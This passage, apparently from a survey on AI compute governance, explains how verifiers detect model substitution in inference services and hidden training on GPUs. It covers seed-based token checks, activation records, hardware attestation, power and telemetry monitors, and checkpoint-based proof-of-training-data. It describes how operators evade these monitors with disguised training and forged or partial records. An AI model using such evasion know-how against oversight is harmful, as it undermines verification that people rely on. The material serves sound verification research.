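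A single token is still weak evidence. In the *DiFR* experiments, models with 4-bit weights produced the same token as the declared model 92% to 93% of the time when they used the same seed, while honest runs matched at least 97% of the time in most configurations. The verifier therefore caps extreme scores, averages all scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and flags the provider if the average exceeds what honest configurations produce.

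Knowing the seed also helps detect changes that can be missed by tests that only measure how surprising the text is. The researchers adjusted the temperature of altered models until their average surprisal matched that of the declared model. Tests based on surprisal did little better than guessing on these models, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the change.

### Comparing the numbers inside the model

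A token is a coarse signal, because a quantized model often picks the same one. The *activations*, the thousands of intermediate numbers that a model computes at each position, change even when the token doesn't. Sending all of them would take too much space. In Activation-DiFR, the second method, the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate a random matrix P with only a few rows. The provider multiplies its activations a by this matrix and sends the result

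f = Pa.

Each number in f is a weighted sum of all the activations, so for a model with 4,096 activations per position, the provider might need to send only eight numbers. The verifier computes the same sums from its own activations and measures the straight-line distance between the two results. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the activations will usually produce a large distance between the results.

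The researchers tested both methods on three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was also the hardest. The *cache* is the model's stored intermediate results from processing earlier text, which providers sometimes compress to 8 bits. The last column covers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, and random guessing again scores 0.5.

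| Method | Change | Tokens | AUC | AUC below 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Token-DiFR | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
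| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The main results, an AUC above 0.999 with 300 tokens and with two, are far better than any result from text alone. A verifier who wants few false alarms should rely on the last column and use somewhat more tokens. The researchers drew the tokens in each batch at random from a large collection, but the tokens of a single answer may all share the same quirks. These figures therefore don't show how well Token-DiFR would judge one 300-token answer.

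Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a different record of activations in *TOPLOC*. Every 32 tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. These are stable to compare because rounding disturbs large values much less than small ones. The provider encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing every last-layer activation for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes.

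Computers store activations as a scale (the exponent) and a string of digits. The verifier recomputes the activations and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents across different chips, software and numbers of chips. A different system prompt, even one of only a few words, caused at least 67 mismatches, and a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no misses. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in these same honest runs, so the zero false-alarm rate needs confirmation on new data.

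For a 13-billion-parameter model, TOPLOC took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it, took 986 seconds to generate and 803 seconds to validate for a single token. At that rate, generating the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

TOPLOC is weaker against quantization. Its developers found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect such changes. In the same paper, a classifier trained on TOPLOC's records did better, but the paper's own method, Activation-DiFR, needed less data. When the provider and verifier used different chips, detecting an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 took 7.25 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 32 with TOPLOC.

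Activation records prove that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run the declared model over the finished answer once, and submit a valid record. *DiFR* argues that this would cancel the provider's savings. That seems too optimistic, because by the paper's own figures processing finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, and Ong and colleagues list this kind of evasion as a limitation of TOPLOC. A verifier who also has the sampling seed can check whether the declared model would have chosen those tokens.

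### Which honest run to compare with

Even with a shared seed, some variation remains in a model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that rounding leaves the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. In its tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the most suspicious score possible. An honest provider that served a million tokens would produce about a thousand of these scores, so a single one isn't enough evidence to accuse a provider.

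The remaining variation depends heavily on the configuration. *DiFR* used vLLM, a popular serving program, on H200 chips as its reference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score was 0.00 for an honest run on the same chips, 0.02 for an honest run on older A100 chips, 0.05 for 4-bit weights, and 0.06 for an honest run with Hugging Face's software. (These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's top-k and top-p cutoffs excluded.) The honest Hugging Face run therefore looked slightly worse than the 4-bit substitution. *DiFR* considers the Hugging Face deviation too large to count as noise, so it leaves those runs out of its main results for this model. It says users can decide whether to tolerate the deviation.

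Matching the verifier's hardware to the provider's matters more when substitution is partial. If a provider on H200 chips took a tenth of its tokens from the 4-bit copy, its average score would be about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a quarter of the average for an honest provider on A100 chips. A threshold that tolerates both types of chip would therefore miss the substitution. When the verifier's chips and software matched the provider's, even the smallest changes tested were detectable within a few thousand tokens. A verifier can therefore apply a much stricter test if the provider declares its hardware.

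A plain average of the scores can miss rare errors. The researchers simulated a bug that made the software pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average didn't reliably detect it. When they set all but the most extreme 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect it perfectly. IRIS and API-TAIL count odd answers to avoid the same problem.

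A verifier can also set a permitted distance instead of listing honest configurations. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes measuring how far the provider's run lies from an idealized run at full precision, and treating small, stable distances as rounding error. *DiFR* suggests introducing a small change, such as an 8-bit cache, and tolerating any deviation no larger than the one it causes. With either approach, the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every setup, but any substitution that stays within the limit is allowed.

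*DiFR* tested Token-DiFR on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using greedy decoding, which needs no seed. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's to the 8-bit reference, matching the precision each company advertised. Outputs from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the references. *DiFR* found from the outputs that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older prompt template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Even a sensitive test can't distinguish an outdated template from a degraded model until the parties agree which template is correct.

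### Letting the hardware vouch for the model

Cai and colleagues see trusted hardware as a way to get proof without comparing outputs. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. When the provider loads its software and the model's weights, the hardware can compute a hash of them, a short string that would change if any bit changed. It then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, which produces a signed statement called an *attestation*. A customer who checks the attestation learns that a genuine chip loaded exactly those files. Because the hash doesn't reveal the weights, this could also work for closed models.

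The customer has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of its keys, and the chip's resistance to physical tampering by its owner. The customer also needs to know which hash belongs to the declared model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes quantizing the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on two kinds of processor. With default settings, three of the four quantization formats produced different files on the two processors, and therefore different hashes. Turning off one compiler optimization made all four match. A declaration may therefore fit several legitimate hashes unless it specifies how the provider built the file, as well as the model and quantization format.

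An attestation covers only the machine that issued it. A provider could attest one server and send most of its traffic to others. To prevent this, the protected software would have to sign every answer together with the prompt it received. Customers could then reject unsigned answers and detect a system prompt added in transit, because the signed prompt would differ from the one they sent. The attested software would also need to be public, because customers can't tell from a hash what unknown code does.

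Cai and colleagues describe the performance overhead as lower than that of zero-knowledge proofs, but it could still be large, since a proof takes a quarter of an hour per token. They stress that adoption is an obstacle, because providers need suitable hardware and have to agree to use it.

### How random checks limit the substitution rate

Seeds and activation records let a verifier check any answer, but re-running all of them would take a lot of compute. Checking a sample is enough if the provider can't tell which answers the verifier will choose. The greedy test above doesn't meet this condition, because a provider could serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a degraded one at other temperatures.

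Rinberg and colleagues set out what a developer would need to check its own servers. An append-only log records every prompt, answer and seed, in a way that exposes later changes. A private random process picks entries to re-run, and no answer leaves the data centre without a matching prompt. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with help from computers it didn't control, used a similar scheme in practice. Contributors had to submit TOPLOC records with their answers before they knew which ones the project would check. The project rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work.

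Suppose the verifier picks n answers at random from such a log and its check never makes a mistake. If the provider replaced a share ρ of the answers, all n would pass with probability (1 − ρ)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on ρ of about 3/n when every answer passes. After 1,000 clean checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the provider replaced less than 0.3% of the answers. The limit is the same whether the log holds a hundred thousand answers or a billion.

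Real checks do make mistakes. Suppose that the check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine answers and catches 80% of substituted ones, and that 10 of the 1,000 answers fail. That is exactly what an honest provider would produce on average, but chance could also have hidden a few substitutions. With 95% confidence, the long-run share of failures is below about 1.7%. By the same formula that IRIS uses, the limit on ρ is then

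(0.017 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9%. A less accurate check has roughly tripled the limit, although the provider may have done nothing wrong.

An incomplete log weakens the limit on ρ much more. If a tenth of the provider's traffic never enters the log, the provider could have used a substitute model for all of that tenth. Even with 1,000 perfect checks, the limit on ρ for the whole service would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.003, or about 10.3%, and no number of further checks of the log could bring it below 10%. Customers could help find missing entries by checking whether their own prompts and answers appear in the log.

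## Hidden training on chips declared to run inference

A complete log of answers records what a provider sent to its customers, but not what else its chips did. An operator could declare that its chips only run inference, serve every answer from the declared model, and use the remaining chip time to train a new one. The declared model would still produce every answer, so tests of text, seeds and activation records would find nothing wrong. A verifier has to monitor the chips to catch hidden training. In this case, the substitution rate ρ is the share of chip time that goes to training instead of the declared work.

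### What training does that inference doesn't

To answer a question, a chip only has to run the text through the model's layers, a step called the *forward pass*. Training adds two steps. The *backward pass*, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. The *optimizer update* then changes the weights accordingly. The chip repeats all three steps with new batches of data until the run ends.

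The steps of training leave different traces in the current that the chip draws. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single GPU and found that the optimizer update made training stand out most.

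When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, and they use less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by about 30% during each exchange. A chip that trains a model alone has no results to exchange, so its power varies much less over each cycle. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the cycle changed the draw by only a few watts.

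A chip's average level of activity is a poor guide to whether it is training, because some inference works the chip as hard as training does. In the *prefill* phase of inference, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In the *decode* phase, it generates the answer token by token, and the chip spends most of the time fetching weights from memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of 286 borderline configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

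Total energy isn't enough to tell whether a chip is training or running inference either. Training uses about three times as much energy per token, but a power meter doesn't measure the number of tokens, and a chip that trains on a few tokens can use as much energy as one that runs inference on more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power alone puts only a weak limit on the amount of undeclared computation. The detectors below therefore rely mainly on how the signals change over time.

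### Classifiers fitted to labelled examples

One way to detect hidden training is to fit a classifier to many labelled examples of training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari did this with nine counters that NVIDIA chips report through standard management software. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip and reveals nothing about a model's weights or data.

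The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second window, their software calculated 166 features, including averages, variability and how regularly the power draw repeats. The window was then classified by a *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

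On runs it hadn't learned from, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. A chip produces 120 separate 30-second windows an hour, so an honest operator would receive nearly four false flags per chip per hour. That would be too many for a verifier to act on each one, so the verifier would need a rule that combines several windows before raising an alarm.

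When the researchers fitted the classifier to eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. Classifiers fitted to a single type did less well, and those fitted to one consumer chip often got fewer than half of the windows right on data-centre chips.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and refitting the classifier each time. The classifier caught all the disguises it had been fitted on. To test it on unfamiliar ones, they grouped the disguises into 20 families, left out one family at a time, and tested the classifier on that family. The average detection rate was 92.2%, but five families were below 90%, and the lowest rate was 42.6%. Disguised training across several GPUs was much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

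Detection was weakest for a family from the last round, in which the researchers designed the disguises with full knowledge of the classifier. Before they refitted the classifier, detection in that round was as low as 6%. The next weakest family, at 59.1%, came from the first round. A verifier would therefore have to keep the classifier secret, and would still be at a disadvantage whenever an operator used a new disguise before the verifier had examples of it.

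A more basic problem with built-in counters is that the operator controls the software that reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this, and their results assume tamper-resistant counters, an authenticated connection to the verifier and protected monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for timing and memory signals that might remain useful when the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it.

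Measuring power outside the chip can reveal activity that the chip's own counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a metered wall socket and compared the meter's readings with the GPU's own across 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the computer used 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported, which is about what the other components need. For some disguised training, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the processor was doing work that the GPU's counters didn't register.

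Gargiulo and Kulp measure the chip's current without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a *Rogowski probe*, a coil that senses changes in current, around the cables that supply power to an H200. The verifier owns the probe, although the operator still controls the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, sampled about 10 million times a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads.

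Their random forest first detects whether a recording shows AI work, and then whether that work is training. It was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't learned from, whereas always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer samples, because nearly all of the useful signal lies at low frequencies, so a verifier could use slower equipment. However, all the inference recordings resembled prefill, and none contained decode, which is how a chatbot produces its answers.

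Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the forest on each disguise after leaving it out of the examples, and the forest detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the other. A separate rule that checks for the optimizer update's brief dip raised the weakest rate to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own recordings of inference and other work, so that result isn't evidence that the rule is safe. It did cause some extra false alarms on recordings held back from the calibration.

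### A model fitted only to declared work

A verifier can avoid predicting disguises by learning what the declared work looks like and flagging everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a *one-class* model, which learns from examples of a single category. The setup was similar to Gargiulo and Kulp's, with a current probe on one H200. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained or served a small language model (168 million parameters), or did other work. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling.

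The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, which capture its rhythm and frequencies but not the strength of the current. It then builds an *isolation forest* from the windows of declared work. Each of the 500 trees repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers at random and splits the windows at a random value, which gradually separates them from one another. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. In the standard formula, its score is

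s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of splits that it takes to isolate the window and c is the number one would expect for a sample of that size. A window that takes the expected number scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71.

Kimpson set the threshold for suspicious scores at 0.629, the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of decode and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows for every kind of disguise, although it was built without any examples of training. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. The 99.9% figure is a little less reliable than the others because Kimpson measured it on recordings that were available during the method's development.

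Kimpson also ran the check over the test day, moving the window forward one second at a time. An alarm started when the check flagged three out of five consecutive windows, and ended after five unflagged windows in a row. The day contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, but for 47, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

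This kind of monitoring has a large advantage over tests that pool a sample of answers, because it examines every second separately, so a small ρ doesn't dilute the evidence. The monitor caught episodes as short as 5.1 seconds. One such episode in 8.8 hours would be a substitution rate of about 0.016%.

The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle, and it included only 28.5 minutes of decode. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none during that much decode is e^(−0.475λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 6.3. The true rate during decode could therefore be as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean about 6,300 false alarms an hour at a site with 1,000 such chips. Someone needs to repeat the test with far more inference.

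For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled examples from the same chip. It also found all 188 episodes, with three alarms during decode and none during idling, and its lowest detection rate on any disguised run was 76%. On this evidence, the one-class model is only slightly more accurate, and its main advantage is that it needs no examples of training. Classifiers fitted to recordings from elsewhere did much worse. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's two forests on their published recordings and applied them to the new ones. The forest fitted with examples of disguised training flagged every window of declared prefill as training. The one fitted without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed one hidden run entirely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, because Kimpson's processing reached only about 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

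An alarm from a one-class model indicates only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the one-class monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. Those alarms would be correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare all their work, but would waste inspectors' time under one that restricts only training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

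### When the reference leaves something out

The one-class model depends entirely on the verifier's reference, which consists of recordings of declared work. Kimpson's reference has two parts. The *fit* is the set of recordings the model learns from, and the *threshold set* is a separate set used to determine which scores count as suspicious. Kimpson left declared work out of one or both parts to see what would go wrong.

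| Work in the fit | Work in the threshold set | Threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared decode and idling | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | 0.629 | All 188 found | One | None |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time | Visible |
| Decode | Decode, idling | 0.786 | All 188 missed | None | Silent |

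When both parts contained only decode, the monitor flagged an idle chip as a violation and raised the alarm almost constantly. It still reacted to training, but its alarms no longer distinguished training from permitted work. Similarly, when the fit didn't include prefill, the monitor flagged every prefill window. These failures make the monitor useless, but they are obvious, because an honest operator would complain at once and the verifier would find the gap in the recordings.

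Adding idling to the threshold set, but not to the fit, removed the false alarms but made the monitor miss all 188 episodes of hidden training. The model was fitted only to decode, so it gave idle windows very high scores, even higher than those of training. Idle windows made up half of the threshold set, and only 5% of the whole set could exceed the threshold, so about nine in ten idle windows had to fall below it. This raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The higher threshold also hid the effect of leaving out prefill, because the monitor now flagged none of it.

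A verifier could easily make this mistake in good faith. If inspectors record only decode and then see constant alarms whenever the chip is idle, raising the threshold until the alarms stop would look like a sensible correction. The resulting monitor would raise as few alarms on declared work as a good one.

In the earlier example with 200 answers, the verifier also had to raise the threshold, in that case to tolerate a repetition penalty, and the test lost most of its power. Raising the threshold was the only option there, but here the verifier can do better by adding the missing kinds of work to the fit. Once the fit included idling and prefill as well as decode, idle windows looked less unusual, the threshold returned to 0.629, and the monitor found every episode. When a composite null hypothesis includes several kinds of permitted work, the verifier should therefore fit the model to all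 of them before setting the threshold.

The verifier can expose a silent failure with a positive control. Kimpson gave both monitors recordings of ordinary, undisguised training. The monitor with the complete reference flagged 100% of the windows, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. A few minutes of known training would be enough to reveal a difference that large. Without the control, the verifier would have no reason to suspect a failure, because neither monitor raised an alarm on declared decode.

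A monitor may pass a control that uses ordinary training, which looks very different from inference, and still miss training that looks more like the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The operator can also contaminate the recordings by doing undeclared work while the verifier is making them, so the verifier has to supervise the recording as well as the monitoring.

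### How stable and how specific the recordings are

Even a complete reference can go out of date, so the verifier should record it over several days. Kimpson recorded decode on four different days, and the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each at the very start of a run. Idling varied more, with the check flagging 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% on the following day, when Kimpson recorded the threshold set. In a smaller experiment, a reference taken from four minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of decode on other days.

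Permitted and hidden work also had similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the hardest hidden run was 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the two threshold recordings, it varied from 0.545 to 0.641. The detection rate would have been the same with a threshold of 0.641, but that is only 0.017 below the run's lowest score.

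The threshold may also partly reflect the recording equipment. The digitiser had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to sample properly, so those frequencies showed up as false low-frequency signals. This hardly affected the training recordings. In the idle recordings, where the current is weak, the false signals could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real ones. Idle windows largely determine the threshold, but Kimpson didn't test whether a different digitiser would change it.

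The biggest unknown for this design is how well it works against operators who adapt to it. The disguises in Kimpson's study weren't designed to defeat the one-class model, and they didn't include the kind that gave the lowest detection rates in the two classifier studies. In principle, a one-class model should be harder to evade than a classifier, because hidden training has to resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training. But nobody has shown this against an operator who knows the model and tries to evade it.

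We also don't know how well the method would work on a busy commercial service. Kimpson's operator served one model in two ways. A real operator might serve dozens of models of different sizes under changing load, and the reference would have to cover all those models and loads. As with the lists of honest configurations for text, each addition to the reference could make violations harder to detect.

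### From one chip to a whole facility

All three studies are small compared with the training that governments would want to detect. Kimpson used one GPU, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs in one machine, with training runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Large training runs spread over many machines, and putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive.

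The slower rhythm of large training runs might allow a verifier to use a single meter on a building's power supply. But the rhythm isn't steady, because slow or overheated chips can delay the whole cycle. The facility study by Kimpson and colleagues therefore uses a technique from sonar. The software divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump. Training produces a path that stays strong as it drifts, but the varied work of inference shouldn't.

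In simulations with a 1% false-alarm rate, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. Moderate drift reduced the detection rate of a simpler test for one fixed frequency from 98% to 23%. Against the strongest disguise, the method detected as few as 27% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, it detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

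These numbers come entirely from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. This matters because some honest inference may also draw power in a similar cycle, for example when a group of servers only does prefill or works through a large batch of requests overnight. A chip's power controller can also produce such a cycle. On an A100, it caused a slow oscillation whenever the load varied.

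### Telling one training run from another

So far, the verifier has only asked whether a chip was training when it should have been doing something else. If the operator declares a training run, the verifier may instead want to know whether the chips carried out that run or another one.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, offers some evidence on this. It also uses a one-class model, but fits it to training instead of permitted inference. The researchers recorded power signals from one GPU and used only training runs of Llama models as the reference. Training runs of Qwen models, which were not in the reference, came out close to it. Inference was further away, and so was the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, was near the boundary.

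This means one set of recordings may be enough to recognise language model training across several developers' models, but it also makes a particular run harder to confirm. If an operator declared that it was training a Llama model and trained a Qwen model instead, this check would probably accept the result. Two runs of the same model on different data should be even harder to tell apart, because the chip performs the same operations in the same order. Kimpson also found that the one-class monitor flagged every window of a run that computed updates and then discarded them, so a verifier couldn't tell from the current whether the model had changed.

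Power readings can give a rough idea of a run's size. The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* tests ways to estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training runs on two older V100 GPUs. Across 88 configurations, the best estimator had a median error of 10.4%. Adding memory and network traffic to a simple power-based estimate raised the median error from 12.9% to 15.1%. Deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

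An estimate like that could distinguish a run from one ten times as large, but it can't detect the partial substitutions that matter most here. If an operator replaced a tenth of a declared run with training on undeclared data, the number of operations would stay the same, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal the change. Skipping that tenth would lower the total by 10%, which is about the size of the estimator's ordinary error. To check what data the model was trained on, the verifier needs evidence that depends on the data and the weights, such as the operator's checkpoints, and has to rerun parts of the training.

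## Declared training runs checked by re-running parts

A developer that declares a training run can give the verifier its record of the run: the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is a *segment*. The verifier has to find out whether the developer produced each checkpoint from the previous one using the declared data.

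Repeating the whole run isn't practical. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Rounding differences would also keep the final weights from matching exactly, but they usually stay small enough for a comparison over a short segment that starts from a saved checkpoint.

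### Proof-of-learning

The idea of re-running only parts comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner keeps checkpoints, a list of the data in each batch, signatures of that data and the training settings, which a thief who copies only the final weights doesn't have. For each *epoch* (one pass through the data), the verifier re-runs the few segments between checkpoints where the weights moved furthest, because an invented checkpoint often requires an unusually large jump. Each re-run has to end close to the recorded checkpoint.

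Later work found that such records could be forged.

Checking what data went into a model is harder than checking who owns the model. Proof-of-learning only has to catch forgers who do less computation than the original run took. A developer who hides some of its data has done the training, has plenty of chips, and may have replaced only a small part of what it declares.

### Tying the record to the data

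Choi and colleagues call this harder problem *proof-of-training-data*. Their protocol starts before training, when the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset. It joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, and ∘ means joining. The number r lets the developer train several times on the same data with different seeds. Public programs then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become *validation data*, which the developer must not train on.

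Changing one bit of one item changes the seed, and therefore the whole order. A developer that trained on one dataset can't declare another, because its checkpoints wouldn't match the order the declared dataset produces. It also can't easily choose a starting point, or arrange the data, so that a false record leads to the model it already has. Choi and colleagues support this last point with an informal argument, not a proof.

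After training, the verifier receives the dataset, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. It recomputes the seed and confirms that the first checkpoint contains the right starting weights. It then checks every segment with tests that take little compute, and re-trains the segments that look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random.

### Testing for fresh memorization

The main cheap test relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. The *loss* on a passage is the model's average surprisal per token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The memorization of a passage d by a checkpoint W is

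M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation data) − (loss on d),

and the change over segment i is

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose that during one segment the validation loss falls from 3.22 to 3.20, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.25 to 3.10. M rises from −0.03 to 0.10, so ΔM is 0.13. The model improved much more on this passage than on text it had never seen, which we would expect if the passage was in that segment's training data.

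A single passage is weak evidence, so the verifier samples about 1% of the segment's claimed data and counts how many passages have a ΔM above the median for all the training data. If the claimed data had no connection with the checkpoint, about half would. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is 0.2%.

The verifier has to find positive evidence of the declared training in the checkpoint. If it doesn't, it takes a larger sample, and if that fails too, it re-trains the segment or rejects the record. In the tests of text outputs, by contrast, an operator passes unless the verifier finds evidence against it.

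Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. On average, the model's memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment.

They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. They tested versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. In the last checkpoints of the smallest model, the ΔM values for fresh and validation data largely overlapped, while the largest model still showed a clear difference. This is encouraging for bigger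 models, but a billion parameters is small by current standards.

Because memorization fades gradually, it also helps the verifier detect a record that joins two different runs. At the join, the new checkpoint shows no memorization of the data declared just before it. The weights also jump there. When the researchers inserted artificial checkpoints to smooth the jump, those checkpoints failed the memorization test because training had not produced them.

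### Omitted and added data

A developer may claim to have trained on data that it never used, for example because it skipped safety training to save money. Let ρ be the share of a segment's claimed data that the developer left out. The model never saw those passages, so they should behave like validation data.

The verifier finds the value of ΔM that only the lowest 10% of validation passages fall below. It then measures f, the share of claimed passages below the same value. If f₀ is the share for passages that the developer did use, then on average

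f = (1 − ρ)f₀ + 0.1ρ.

The first term can't be negative, so ρ is at most f/0.1.

Suppose f₀ is 0.5%. For an honest developer, f is 0.5% and the upper limit on ρ is 5%. If the developer skipped 5% of the data, f rises to 0.975% and the limit to about 10%. If it skipped half, the limit is 52.5%. A limit of 10% gives the verifier a reason to re-train the segment, but it doesn't prove that any data was skipped, since the true share could be zero.

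In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The test distinguished even the 5% omission, about 25 million tokens per segment, from complete training, using only 1% of the data. The researchers did not try smaller omissions. The formula assumes that the developer leaves out passages at random. If the developer skipped only one kind of data, such as safety examples, the verifier would do better to test those examples separately.

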